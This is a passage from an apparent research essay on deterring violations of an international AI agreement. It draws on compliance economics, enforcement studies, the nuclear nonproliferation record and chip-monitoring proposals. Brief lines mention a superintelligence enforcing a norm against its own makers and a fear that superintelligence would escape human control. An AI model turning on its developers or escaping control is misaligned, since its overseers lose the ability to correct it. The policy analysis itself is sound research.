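Detection might come too late under Plan A, in which the world pauses software progress but keeps adding chips, reaching about 100 times as many by 2033 and 10,000 times as many by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI could use those chips to improve itself much faster. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute makes such a takeoff about five times faster. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040.

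The response might also be too slow, because a government planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, send troops to defend its data centres and copy its model elsewhere before an attack. Adding countries makes deterrence harder. Some European data centres would be within China's reach and others within America's, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach.

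Forethought's main worry is that the victim would choose not to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop the victim from punishing a violator, since the victim would lose its own data centres too. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot economy to prevent a quick recovery. China would end up further behind the United States, because the plan lets countries keep their old chips in storage and the United States has far more of them. Forethought estimates that China's compute would fall from half of America's to a tenth.

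In a simple version of this decision, a government counts the harm from destroying the rival's data centres as 3, including its own losses, and the harm from living under the rival's dominance as 9. If the rival's project has a 50% chance of success, the government gains by acting only if it is at least 67% sure that the violation is real. Ambiguous evidence therefore lowers r even when the government has every weapon it needs. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would attack without human approval. It also suggests starting with limits on compute and slow software progress, although software is more likely to leak to hidden projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

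Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents argue about a risky training method until they reach a bargain. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and believed that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current race.

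The critic answered that early-warning radar can detect incoming missiles, but nothing comparable would reveal an AI takeoff, so a panel of experts who disagree would have to judge the evidence. A country could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for instance, China might gain from destroying both countries' data centres. Greater fear of such an attack would make governments less willing to sign.

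A separate question about q is whether a project using only the hidden 1.5% could suddenly leap ahead. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the group's forecast argues that such leaps by projects with far less compute than the leaders have been rare. If one did happen, the deterrent could fail quickly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would happen if both governments learned of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on hidden chips. For deterrence to hold, each would have to fear the system itself enough not to use it, without knowing what the other was doing.

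Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes to deter violators with a public agreement that anyone who gains from breaking an AI treaty should afterwards lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that shared human values would know of this norm and might enforce it against its own makers. Manheim concedes that a system might obey its makers instead, but thinks building such a system would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A government confident that it could control the system would probably not be deterred.

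### Caught once

Other researchers are more hopeful about detection because a secret violator fails the first time anyone catches it, while an open attacker can try again after each failure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring data centres, makes this argument with a model from cryptography. If random checks had only a 1% chance of exposing each forbidden computing job, a project that needed 300 such jobs would have a 95% chance of being caught.

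Several kinds of monitoring can combine in the same way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. If each had a 20% chance of catching a project and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 74%. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. A violator can also practise on copies of the equipment before trying anything at a monitored site.

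The draft also discusses false positives. A failed check could mean cheating, a software bug or a memory error caused by a cosmic ray. If inspectors made a million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would have about one false alarm a day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely dismissing them would give cheats an excuse. The draft proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of deeper investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. These investigations take time, and innocent states also need protection from mistaken findings. If a state that complied still had a 10% chance of suffering the full penalty, the required p for the modest prize would rise from 0.63 to 0.69.

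### What inspectors could find today

Nobody has published a value of p for hidden AI projects to compare with the 0.63 and 0.80 in the table. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100 chips) in its sample, but missed the smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide these data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days,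 so inspectors could easily miss a single forbidden run. Gaining a decisive advantage might take much longer. If the AI Futures Project is right that a hidden project would need at least ten years, a 15% chance of discovery each year would be enough to reach 0.80, but if a hidden project needed only one year, inspectors would need an 80% chance of discovering it in that year.

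## What field studies and experiments show about why companies comply

In Becker's model, a company breaks a rule whenever obeying it costs more than the expected fine. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American polluters did not seem to behave this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely audited them and seldom fined the violators it found. It usually responded to a violation with a notice ordering the firm to comply, according to *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003). Yet most firms apparently obeyed the rules much of the time. Economists now call this the Harrington paradox.

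Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that researchers usually have no reliable record of what a firm does when nobody inspects it. Some of the puzzling apparent compliance may therefore be undetected cheating.

### Harrington's answer

Harrington proposed that regulators sort firms into two groups by their record. Firms in good standing face few inspections and small fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group, which faces more inspections and larger fines, and it can leave only after an inspector finds it complying. Firms in the second group may obey to regain good standing, even if obeying costs more than the fines they would otherwise expect to pay.

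Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose in each round whether to comply or violate. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars. Students in good standing had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 if caught violating, so a violation cost them 10 on average. Students who had lost good standing had a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so a violation cost them 150 on average, still 50 less than complying. But if they complied and were inspected, they had a 90% chance of returning to good standing, where violations cost less. A student who calculated correctly would therefore comply after losing good standing. If the chance of return were only 10%, violating would be the better choice whether or not a student was in good standing.

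Under the model, the same student would always cheat while in good standing and always comply in the second group. Over a long period, a firm in this position would comply only about 31% of the time. The students actually complied 11% of the time in good standing and 63% of the time in the second group.

Two field studies that Cason and Gangadharan cite fit Harrington's account. American pulp and paper firms caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months. In Canada, inspections of petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

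An AI agreement could copy this system, but it would do little to prevent a first offence, because a trusted developer would have the least to fear. The incentive also depends on how much a firm cares about the future. In the experiment, there was a 90% chance that each round would be followed by another. If that chance fell below about 49%, with the same fines and costs, violating would become the better choice even in the second group. A developer that expects the race to end before the next round of inspections has little reason to protect its record.

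Other economists doubt parts of the explanation. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may not hold when the regulator does not know how much compliance costs each firm. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that the EPA tolerated some violations to obtain more compliance elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics put more weight on social norms and corporate culture.

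Nyborg and Telle argue that because prosecution costs money, a regulator with a small budget can credibly threaten a few violators but not hundreds. Suppose 1,000 firms would each have to spend $20,000 to comply, and each dollar the regulator spends on a case produces two dollars of penalty. If all the others comply, a budget of just over $10,000 would deter any single firm from cheating. If all 1,000 cheat, the same budget produces penalties of only about $20 per firm, and restoring compliance would take more than $10 million. The industry can therefore settle into either general compliance or general cheating under the same law and budget.

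There are few frontier developers, so a regulator might be able to afford a case against every one. Nyborg and Telle also explain why regulators issue warnings. Norway's pollution authority usually sends violators a letter and prosecutes only those that ignore it, which keeps a few honest mistakes from using up the budget and leading to cheating across the industry. A warning can get a factory to fix neglected maintenance, but it comes too late when a developer has already finished a forbidden training run and copied the model.

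### What two reviews of the evidence found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of whether legal measures reduce corporate crime. They defined corporate crime broadly, from price-fixing to a missing safety report, and searched 41 databases and other sources. They found 265 eligible studies, though many lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect. According to the published abstract, the summary includes 106 studies.

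They sorted the measures into types. "Law" means the existence or tightening of a statute, and "punitive sanctions" covers fines, prosecutions and prison. "Regulatory policy" means routine oversight, such as inspections and agency budgets. "Multiple treatments" covers studies that combined several measures into one variable. The table gives average effects on companies from studies that compared firms at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending. A "difference" is the gap in offending between two groups of firms, in standard deviations, and a "correlation" measures how closely more of the treatment goes with less offending.

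| Treatment | Number of effects averaged | Average effect on companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | Difference of 0.02 | Narrowly not |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference of 0.20 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference of 0.87 | Yes |
| Multiple treatments | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

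The results for regulatory policy conflict. Simpson and colleagues speculate that beyond some point more regulation makes companies defiant. Harrington's theory suggests a simpler explanation, that regulators may inspect past offenders more often. The worst firms would then have the most inspections, and in a study that compares firms at a single moment, inspections could appear to cause offending.

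*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a second review by four of the same researchers, covered 80 effects from 58 studies. It reported that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, although the result varied with the type of study. According to the summary of the 2014 review, regulatory policy worked consistently only on individuals, and none of its effects on companies was significant. The two reviews' findings are closer than that summary suggests, because the 2014 results include the significant 0.87 in the table.

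Both reviews found that combinations of measures had a consistent effect on individuals and companies. The effect was small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining consistent inspections with cooperation and education, as part of a wider mix of measures.

In his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist John Braithwaite found these conclusions credible and thought that more frequent inspections were particularly important. He disagreed with the reviewers' call for more consistent measures of corporate crime. He argued that governments enforce safety laws to reduce deaths and injuries, so researchers should also use studies of whether inspections reduce accidents. By the same reasoning, an AI inspectorate would judge its work mainly by whether it had prevented dangerous systems,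 rather than by whether it had reduced late paperwork.

The underlying evidence is weak. In the 2014 review, older studies and those without statistical controls tended to find stronger deterrence, which suggests that poor methods exaggerate the effect. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review and low confidence in its successor. The reviewers later argued in *Using Meta-analysis Under Conditions Of Definitional Ambiguity* (2018) that averaging results is problematic in a field that defines its subject loosely. Most of the offences in the average also have little in common with a secret training run that has irreversible consequences.

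### How one fine affects other companies

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tracked water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators issued only 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000.

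An additional fine reduced violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Shimshack and Ward conclude that mills watch how regulators treat their neighbours and revise their estimate of the risk. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect than a fine, and they detected no effect from formal orders and notices that carried no fine.

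These findings support Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to publicise enforcement. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so news of a fine against one would reach the others at once.

The mills, however, reported their own emissions every month, and most of the violations in the data came from those reports. Employees could go to prison for filing false ones. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher emissions when inspectors were present and found no significant difference. Their test could not detect a mill that cleaned up quickly when an inspector arrived, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars later ran cleanly only during tests. We can also learn little from it about a developer hiding an entire project, who would not file monthly reports on it.

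A two-thirds reduction in violations is a large gain for a river, where each prevented discharge helps, but under an AI agreement the remaining third could include the violation that matters most. In a later paper on frequent and infrequent violators, Shimshack and Ward (2019) do not assume their water pollution results will apply elsewhere, and they offer regulators a method for working out the best penalties from their own data.

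### Who pays the auditor

The strongest experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their auditors, and some could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59%.

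The researchers randomly selected half of the plants for a different system, in which the regulator assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most.

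The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if developers chose and paid the auditors who checked their training runs. The trial suggests that a regulator should assign the auditors and have someone else repeat part of their work. Random assignment makes Duflo and colleagues' results more convincing than a comparison of firms that differ in many other ways, but the results apply to conduct that an auditor can measure at a known address. Engineers could return to a chimney a few weeks later and take another sample, but inspectors could not revisit a data centre that nobody had declared, and a developer could delete the records of a training run before a second auditor arrived.

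### Neighbours, customers and reputation

Companies face social and political pressure as well as fines and inspections. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, in *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They found that tighter regulation and political pressure had brought large environmental improvements over 30 years, and that many mills did more than the law required. In *Social license and environmental protection*, the same researchers call this kind of pressure a "social license", meaning that a company must meet society's expectations, including those that go beyond the law.

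A pulp mill cannot easily move, and its neighbours can see and smell what it does. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009) covers a different case, the trucking industry, where, as the title indicates, social pressure was not enough. Frontier developers are famous, and in that respect they are more like mills than trucking firms. But people can disapprove only of what they know about, and outsiders cannot observe a secret training run the way neighbours can observe a mill. The pulp-mill study is also small, and it cannot separate the effect of public pressure from that of the stricter laws that often follow it.

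In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) used share prices to estimate how much companies lose when their reputation is damaged. They examined 585 American companies that the financial regulator pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. After allowing for those penalties and the correction of the false accounts, they estimated that damage to reputation cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties combined.

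*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that violators' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, so damage to their reputations added almost nothing to the loss. False accounts do much more damage to a company's reputation, probably because they harm the investors it depends on, while pollution mostly harms people who don't buy from it or lend to it.

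A forbidden training run is closer to pollution in this respect, because its risks fall on the whole world and some customers might even welcome a more capable model. For the earlier hypothetical developer that loses its $5 billion gain if caught, a reputational loss of 7.5 times the maximum fine would lower the break-even detection probability from 0.81 to about 0.33, but relying on customers to punish violators would be a considerable risk. The $50 billion loss in the earlier example would probably require a government to withdraw the developer's licence.

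Share-price studies include only companies that were caught. They can estimate how much a company loses when it is caught, but not how many companies comply because they fear that loss.

### What managers say they would do

Researchers can also describe a hypothetical crime to managers and ask how likely they would be to commit it. These vignette experiments change one detail at a time, such as the chance of detection or an order from a superior. *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (Paternoster and Simpson, 1996) reports a study of this kind with people in business-school programmes. Threats of punishment influenced respondents who had weak moral objections to the act. What respondents stood to gain or lose hardly mattered if they thought the act was seriously wrong.

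If AI researchers respond similarly, an agreement would need less enforcement among staff who believe in its purpose. Staff who consider the limit pointless, or who think safety depends on their own company winning the race, would be harder to restrain.

A vignette can describe the exact violation that an AI agreement is meant to prevent, which no record of past offences can do. But respondents risk nothing by their answers, so an executive who rejects a forbidden training run in a questionnaire might decide differently when a competitor is six months ahead. In the 2014 review, studies based on self-reports mostly found stronger deterrence than studies based on official records.

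### Frontier developers

Frontier developers differ from mills in ways that could make them easier to deter. There are few of them, and journalists and governments follow what they do. They also depend on a small number of highly skilled researchers, who could leave if their employer broke the law. None of these studies measured whether the risk of losing researchers deters violations, and it would have no effect on a project whose staff approved of the violation.

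Competition can give an AI developer a stronger reason to break the rules than a mill has to violate its permit. The mill saves some money, and its competitors can usually survive the disadvantage, whereas the developer may believe that whoever builds the next system first will take most of the market. Most of the evidence comes from firms that stood to save only a modest amount from a violation and would face the same regulator again the next year.

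Rare violations are also hard to study. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of secretly breaking an agreement in a given year, they would commit one violation every ten years on average. The 217 mills committed 423 violations in nine years, enough for Shimshack and Ward to compare what happened with and without a recent fine. No field study could make that comparison for forbidden training runs before the damage was done. Researchers can measure deterrence of frequent, minor breaches, such as late safety reports, but must then judge whether the findings apply to rare, serious ones.

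AI developers' record on smaller promises gives some indication of their conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was a little over half, but for protecting models from theft it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also score zero.

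In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They objected that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute is an example of how a company treats a pledge that carries no penalty.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework, which it had written itself, required those safeguards only if a model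 could also act on its own for long periods.

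## What the nuclear record shows about deterring states

Dozens of governments have considered building nuclear weapons, and several worked on them in secret after promising not to. Their decisions are the best-documented cases of states weighing a large military gain against the risk of discovery. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check civilian nuclear material. A member that cheats risks anything from lost trade to an air strike.

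### Sanctions threatened and sanctions imposed

Sanctions have rarely stopped a government that was already building a bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that they work mainly before a programme starts. He used a statistical analysis of countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

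The threat of sanctions works best on states that depend on the United States for trade and security, because they have the most to lose. Their leaders anticipate the risk and don't start weapons programs. The governments that go ahead are insulated, inward-looking regimes, and these are the ones the United States sanctions. Miller calls this a selection effect, because sanctions are imposed, and so become visible, in the cases where they are least likely to work.

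In a hypothetical example, 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fourteen of them depend on the United States and drop the idea when threatened with sanctions. The other six start programmes, suffer sanctions and carry on. A researcher who studied only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of zero, although the threat had deterred 14 of the 20 governments.

The timing fits Miller's account. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. But NPT membership also grew in those decades, and supplier countries tightened their export controls. Dependence on the United States also often comes with American protection, which makes a bomb less useful. Miller's correlation could therefore partly reflect a smaller gain from cheating (G) rather than a larger loss if caught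 (L). South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence against that reading, because both faced severe threats and had already started programmes, but gave them up to preserve their ties with Washington. Julia MacDonald found Miller's emphasis on sanctions convincing in a roundtable that ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published on his later book.

A threat of sanctions also requires a believable promise to lift them. Miller (2019) recommended that governments make relief prompt and meaningful after a bargain, and put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes with the target country. If the United States would keep its sanctions in place anyway because of another dispute, threatening them adds nothing to L.

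Under an AI agreement, American threats would probably work best on countries that need American chips and protection. China depends on the United States far less than Taiwan did. Miller's data also cannot show what would deter the United States, because the United States made the threats in all of his cases.

### How often hidden programmes succeeded

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) sorted nuclear programmes by how states pursued the bomb. Sprinters build it openly and as fast as they can. Hedgers acquire much of the technology but stop short of a weapon. States in "sheltered pursuit" rely on a great power to protect them while they work. Hiders work in secret. In his later book *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang argues that many leaders hide or find a protector because they fear that other states will stop them.

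According to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*, Narang counted at least 29 countries that made some nuclear effort, 19 that tried to develop bombs and 10 that succeeded. In a book review, Switzer (2024) says 10 states tried in secret.

| Strategy | States that tried to build a bomb | States that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six |
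| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three |
| Hiding | Ten states, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa | South Africa |

Rivals did not necessarily catch and stop all of the nine in ten programmes that failed. Hiders tended to be weaker states than sprinters, and some might have failed without any outside pressure. Secrecy also slows a project down. Narang told IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that hiding forces inefficiencies into a programme and gives other countries time to detect it. The need to hide therefore lowers the chance that the project works (q) and gives inspectors more years to look.

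Narang also explains why leaders tried despite these odds. He told MIT News that they often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". A record of frequent failure may not deter a leader who expects to stay in power. For example, a leader might value the bomb at 1, be sure the project would work if left alone, and expect to lose only a reactor worth 0.1 if caught. Rivals would then need a 91% chance of catching and stopping the project to deter him. If he also expected to lose power, which he values at 5, a chance of about 16% would be enough.

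According to Switzer, great powers could have stopped all three sheltered programmes but had other priorities. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and China tolerated a nuclear-armed North Korea that kept American and South Korean forces at a distance. Under an AI agreement, a country that hosted important data centres or military bases might expect similar leniency. The chance of a response (r) can fall to almost zero when the country able to respond needs the violator's help.

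### Four programmes

The starting dates in the table are approximate, because governments usually move from research to a weapons programme by degrees.

| Programme | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, from about 1967 | Five years or less | American intelligence | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 | Taiwan gave up without a bomb |
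| Iraq, from about 1982 | About nine years | UN and IAEA inspectors, after the 1991 Gulf War | Compulsory inspections and destruction of equipment | No bomb |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, from about 2001 | About six years | Israeli intelligence | Israeli air strike in September 2007 | Reactor destroyed |
| North Korea, from about 1980 | A few years for the reactor, about 12 for evidence of undeclared plutonium | American satellites, then IAEA inspectors | Negotiations, aid and sanctions | First nuclear test in 2006 |

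Taiwan faced a high p, a high r and a high L. The CIA completed a secret estimate of Taiwan's nuclear intentions in November 1972, and American pressure later in the decade ended its plans for a plutonium separation plant. The United States was also Taiwan's main protector, so Taiwan could have lost its security by defying it. Yet Taiwan quietly resumed some of the work in the 1980s, so even a strong response had deterred it for only about a decade. In January 1988 a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor.

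In Iraq, p was close to zero for routine inspections. The country belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre in the 1980s to check the material it had declared. They did not discover the enrichment programme, part of which was at the same site. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into secret enrichment, so the attack may have made the next project harder to find. The programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to accept intrusive inspections. L is hard to estimate from this case because most of Iraq's losses resulted from the invasion.

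Israel discovered Syria's al-Kibar reactor just in time to bomb it. Syria had built the reactor, a North Korean design, above ground, where nobody expected it. Narang told MIT News that President Bashar al-Assad "came within weeks of the finish line", meaning a working reactor; a bomb would have taken much longer. But bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, so Israel might have been unable to strike if it had found the reactor a few months later. The United States had declined to strike, so r depended on one country's willingness to act alone. L was small, because Assad lost the reactor but stayed in power for another 17 years, until rebels overthrew him for other reasons.

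The United States did not publicly present its evidence about the reactor until April 2008. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* examines why the US government publicised some nuclear violations that it knew about and kept quiet about others. Publicity can rally support for punishment, but it can also persuade other states that the rules are failing. An AI agreement that relied on national intelligence agencies would face the same difficulty, because a government might not disclose a violation that its agency had detected.

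North Korea's p was high and its r was low. American satellites photographed the reactor at Yongbyon under construction in the early 1980s, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze the reactor for eight years. But China protected North Korea from the harshest sanctions, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul if anyone attacked. The country left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Sanctions since then have imposed a considerable L but have not made it disarm.

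American intelligence noticed both Taiwan's and North Korea's programmes early. Taiwan's protector wanted the programme stopped, while North Korea's preferred to tolerate it. Detecting North Korea's programme earlier would have made little difference unless someone had also been willing to respond. Neither the United States nor China has a protector that could force it to end an AI project, so r would depend on what each would risk in a confrontation with the other.

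### Why states keep treaties

These four governments pursued weapons on purpose, but most treaty breaches seem less deliberate. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states usually intend to keep their agreements. States enter treaties by consent after long negotiations, officials tend to follow established rules because reconsidering every decision takes a lot of time and effort, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance, so they treat this tendency as a useful assumption rather than a finding.

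Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent treaty violations to the fact that treaty language is often ambiguous, some governments lack the money or expertise to comply, and economies take time to change. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries without the technical capacity to collect the data, so punishing them would have achieved little. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical help and open discussion of suspicious conduct, so that a deliberate violator eventually runs out of excuses.

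Chayes and Chayes use a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia as an example. A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to be near a country's borders and face outwards, but the Soviet Union built this one about 700 kilometres inland. The United States complained for years and linked the issue to further arms control. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. Chayes and Chayes think the United States could be patient because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain, under which neither side would deploy a full missile defence.

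Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. They compare governments to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy pieces. They say that to judge whether enforcement matters, researchers have to consider a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

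In their model, deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a set number of periods. Threatening two periods of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment need not resemble the offence or match the harm to the victim.

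Several arms agreements fit this argument. The first American-Soviet limits on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the next agreement allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and all the main parties cheated. Two American aircraft carriers each exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, so p was low, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about, so r was low too.

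The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% are exceptions, because they were deep but had no formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing and then disappeared, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because it lets them reclassify an inconvenient case as shallow.

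Both sides cite the rules against oil pollution by tankers. Until 1978, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where inspectors could rarely check, and many ships broke the limits. Governments then required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could also detain a ship without them, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule raised both p and the expected penalty, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

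An agreement that asked states to give up a decisive advantage would be extremely deep, so Downs and colleagues' argument fits it better. Their model also assumes that the victim can punish a violator later, which a decisive advantage could make impossible. Chayes and Chayes themselves expect security treaties to require strict compliance because the stakes are high, and note that governments have dealt severely with suspected breaches of the NPT.

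Their account is more useful for the agreement's smaller members. A country with few technical experts might fail to notice a forbidden training run on its territory, and it would benefit more from help with monitoring than from sanctions. If the United States and China both came to believe that superintelligence would escape their control, the agreement would become shallower in Downs and colleagues' sense, because each would have reason to hold back even without it. G would then be small or even negative. The dispute over how much enforcement an AI agreement needs is therefore partly about what governments believe they could gain by breaking it.

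Those beliefs can change after a treaty is in force. Downs and colleagues saw the nonproliferation system weakening in the 1990s as nuclear weapons became relatively cheaper, and cheaper training would likewise make it more tempting to break a fixed limit on AI. Using data on violations, Kaplow (2014) found strong support for the idea that the nonproliferation system's track record also affects later compliance.

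### Where the comparison breaks down

Ten hidden nuclear programmes are a very small sample. If each had the same independent chance of failure, nine failures would be consistent with any chance between about 55% and almost 100%. The classification also involves judgement. Narang told IndraStra in 2017 that North Korea's secretive development had succeeded, but his later book classifies the country as sheltered by China. Counting it as a hider would raise the successes from one in ten to two in eleven.

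The data also omit any programme that nobody discovered. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. American officials had suspected a programme but had little concrete information about it. If the South African government had kept quiet, the record might show only nine states that tried to hide a programme, all of which failed. Cancelled projects that left little behind are even easier to miss, so the average time to discovery in the known cases is probably an underestimate.

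The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep their weapons, and those powers have done much to restrain other states. An AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest states as well, so the states enforcing it would also be the members with the most to gain from cheating.

Nuclear projects leave physical traces that AI projects do not. Enriching uranium produces tiny particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces and identify years later. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre running permitted services. In this respect AI may have more in common with biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed for years in laboratories that appeared civilian. But AI projects need large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and records of chip sales might reveal a project before its data centre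 is running.

The most important difference between nuclear and AI projects may be how long they take. Syria spent about six years on a reactor that was not yet producing plutonium, and even Taiwan's programme may have run for five years before American intelligence understood it. If detection took as long for a covert AI project that needed only one or two years, the project could finish before anyone found it.

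## How often insiders expose companies and governments

Employees know about a secret AI project from the day they join it, long before a satellite could photograph its data centre. If one of them reports it early enough, inspectors don't have to find it. Whether anyone reports it depends largely on how much harm they would face for doing so, and a government can do far more harm to its staff than a company can.

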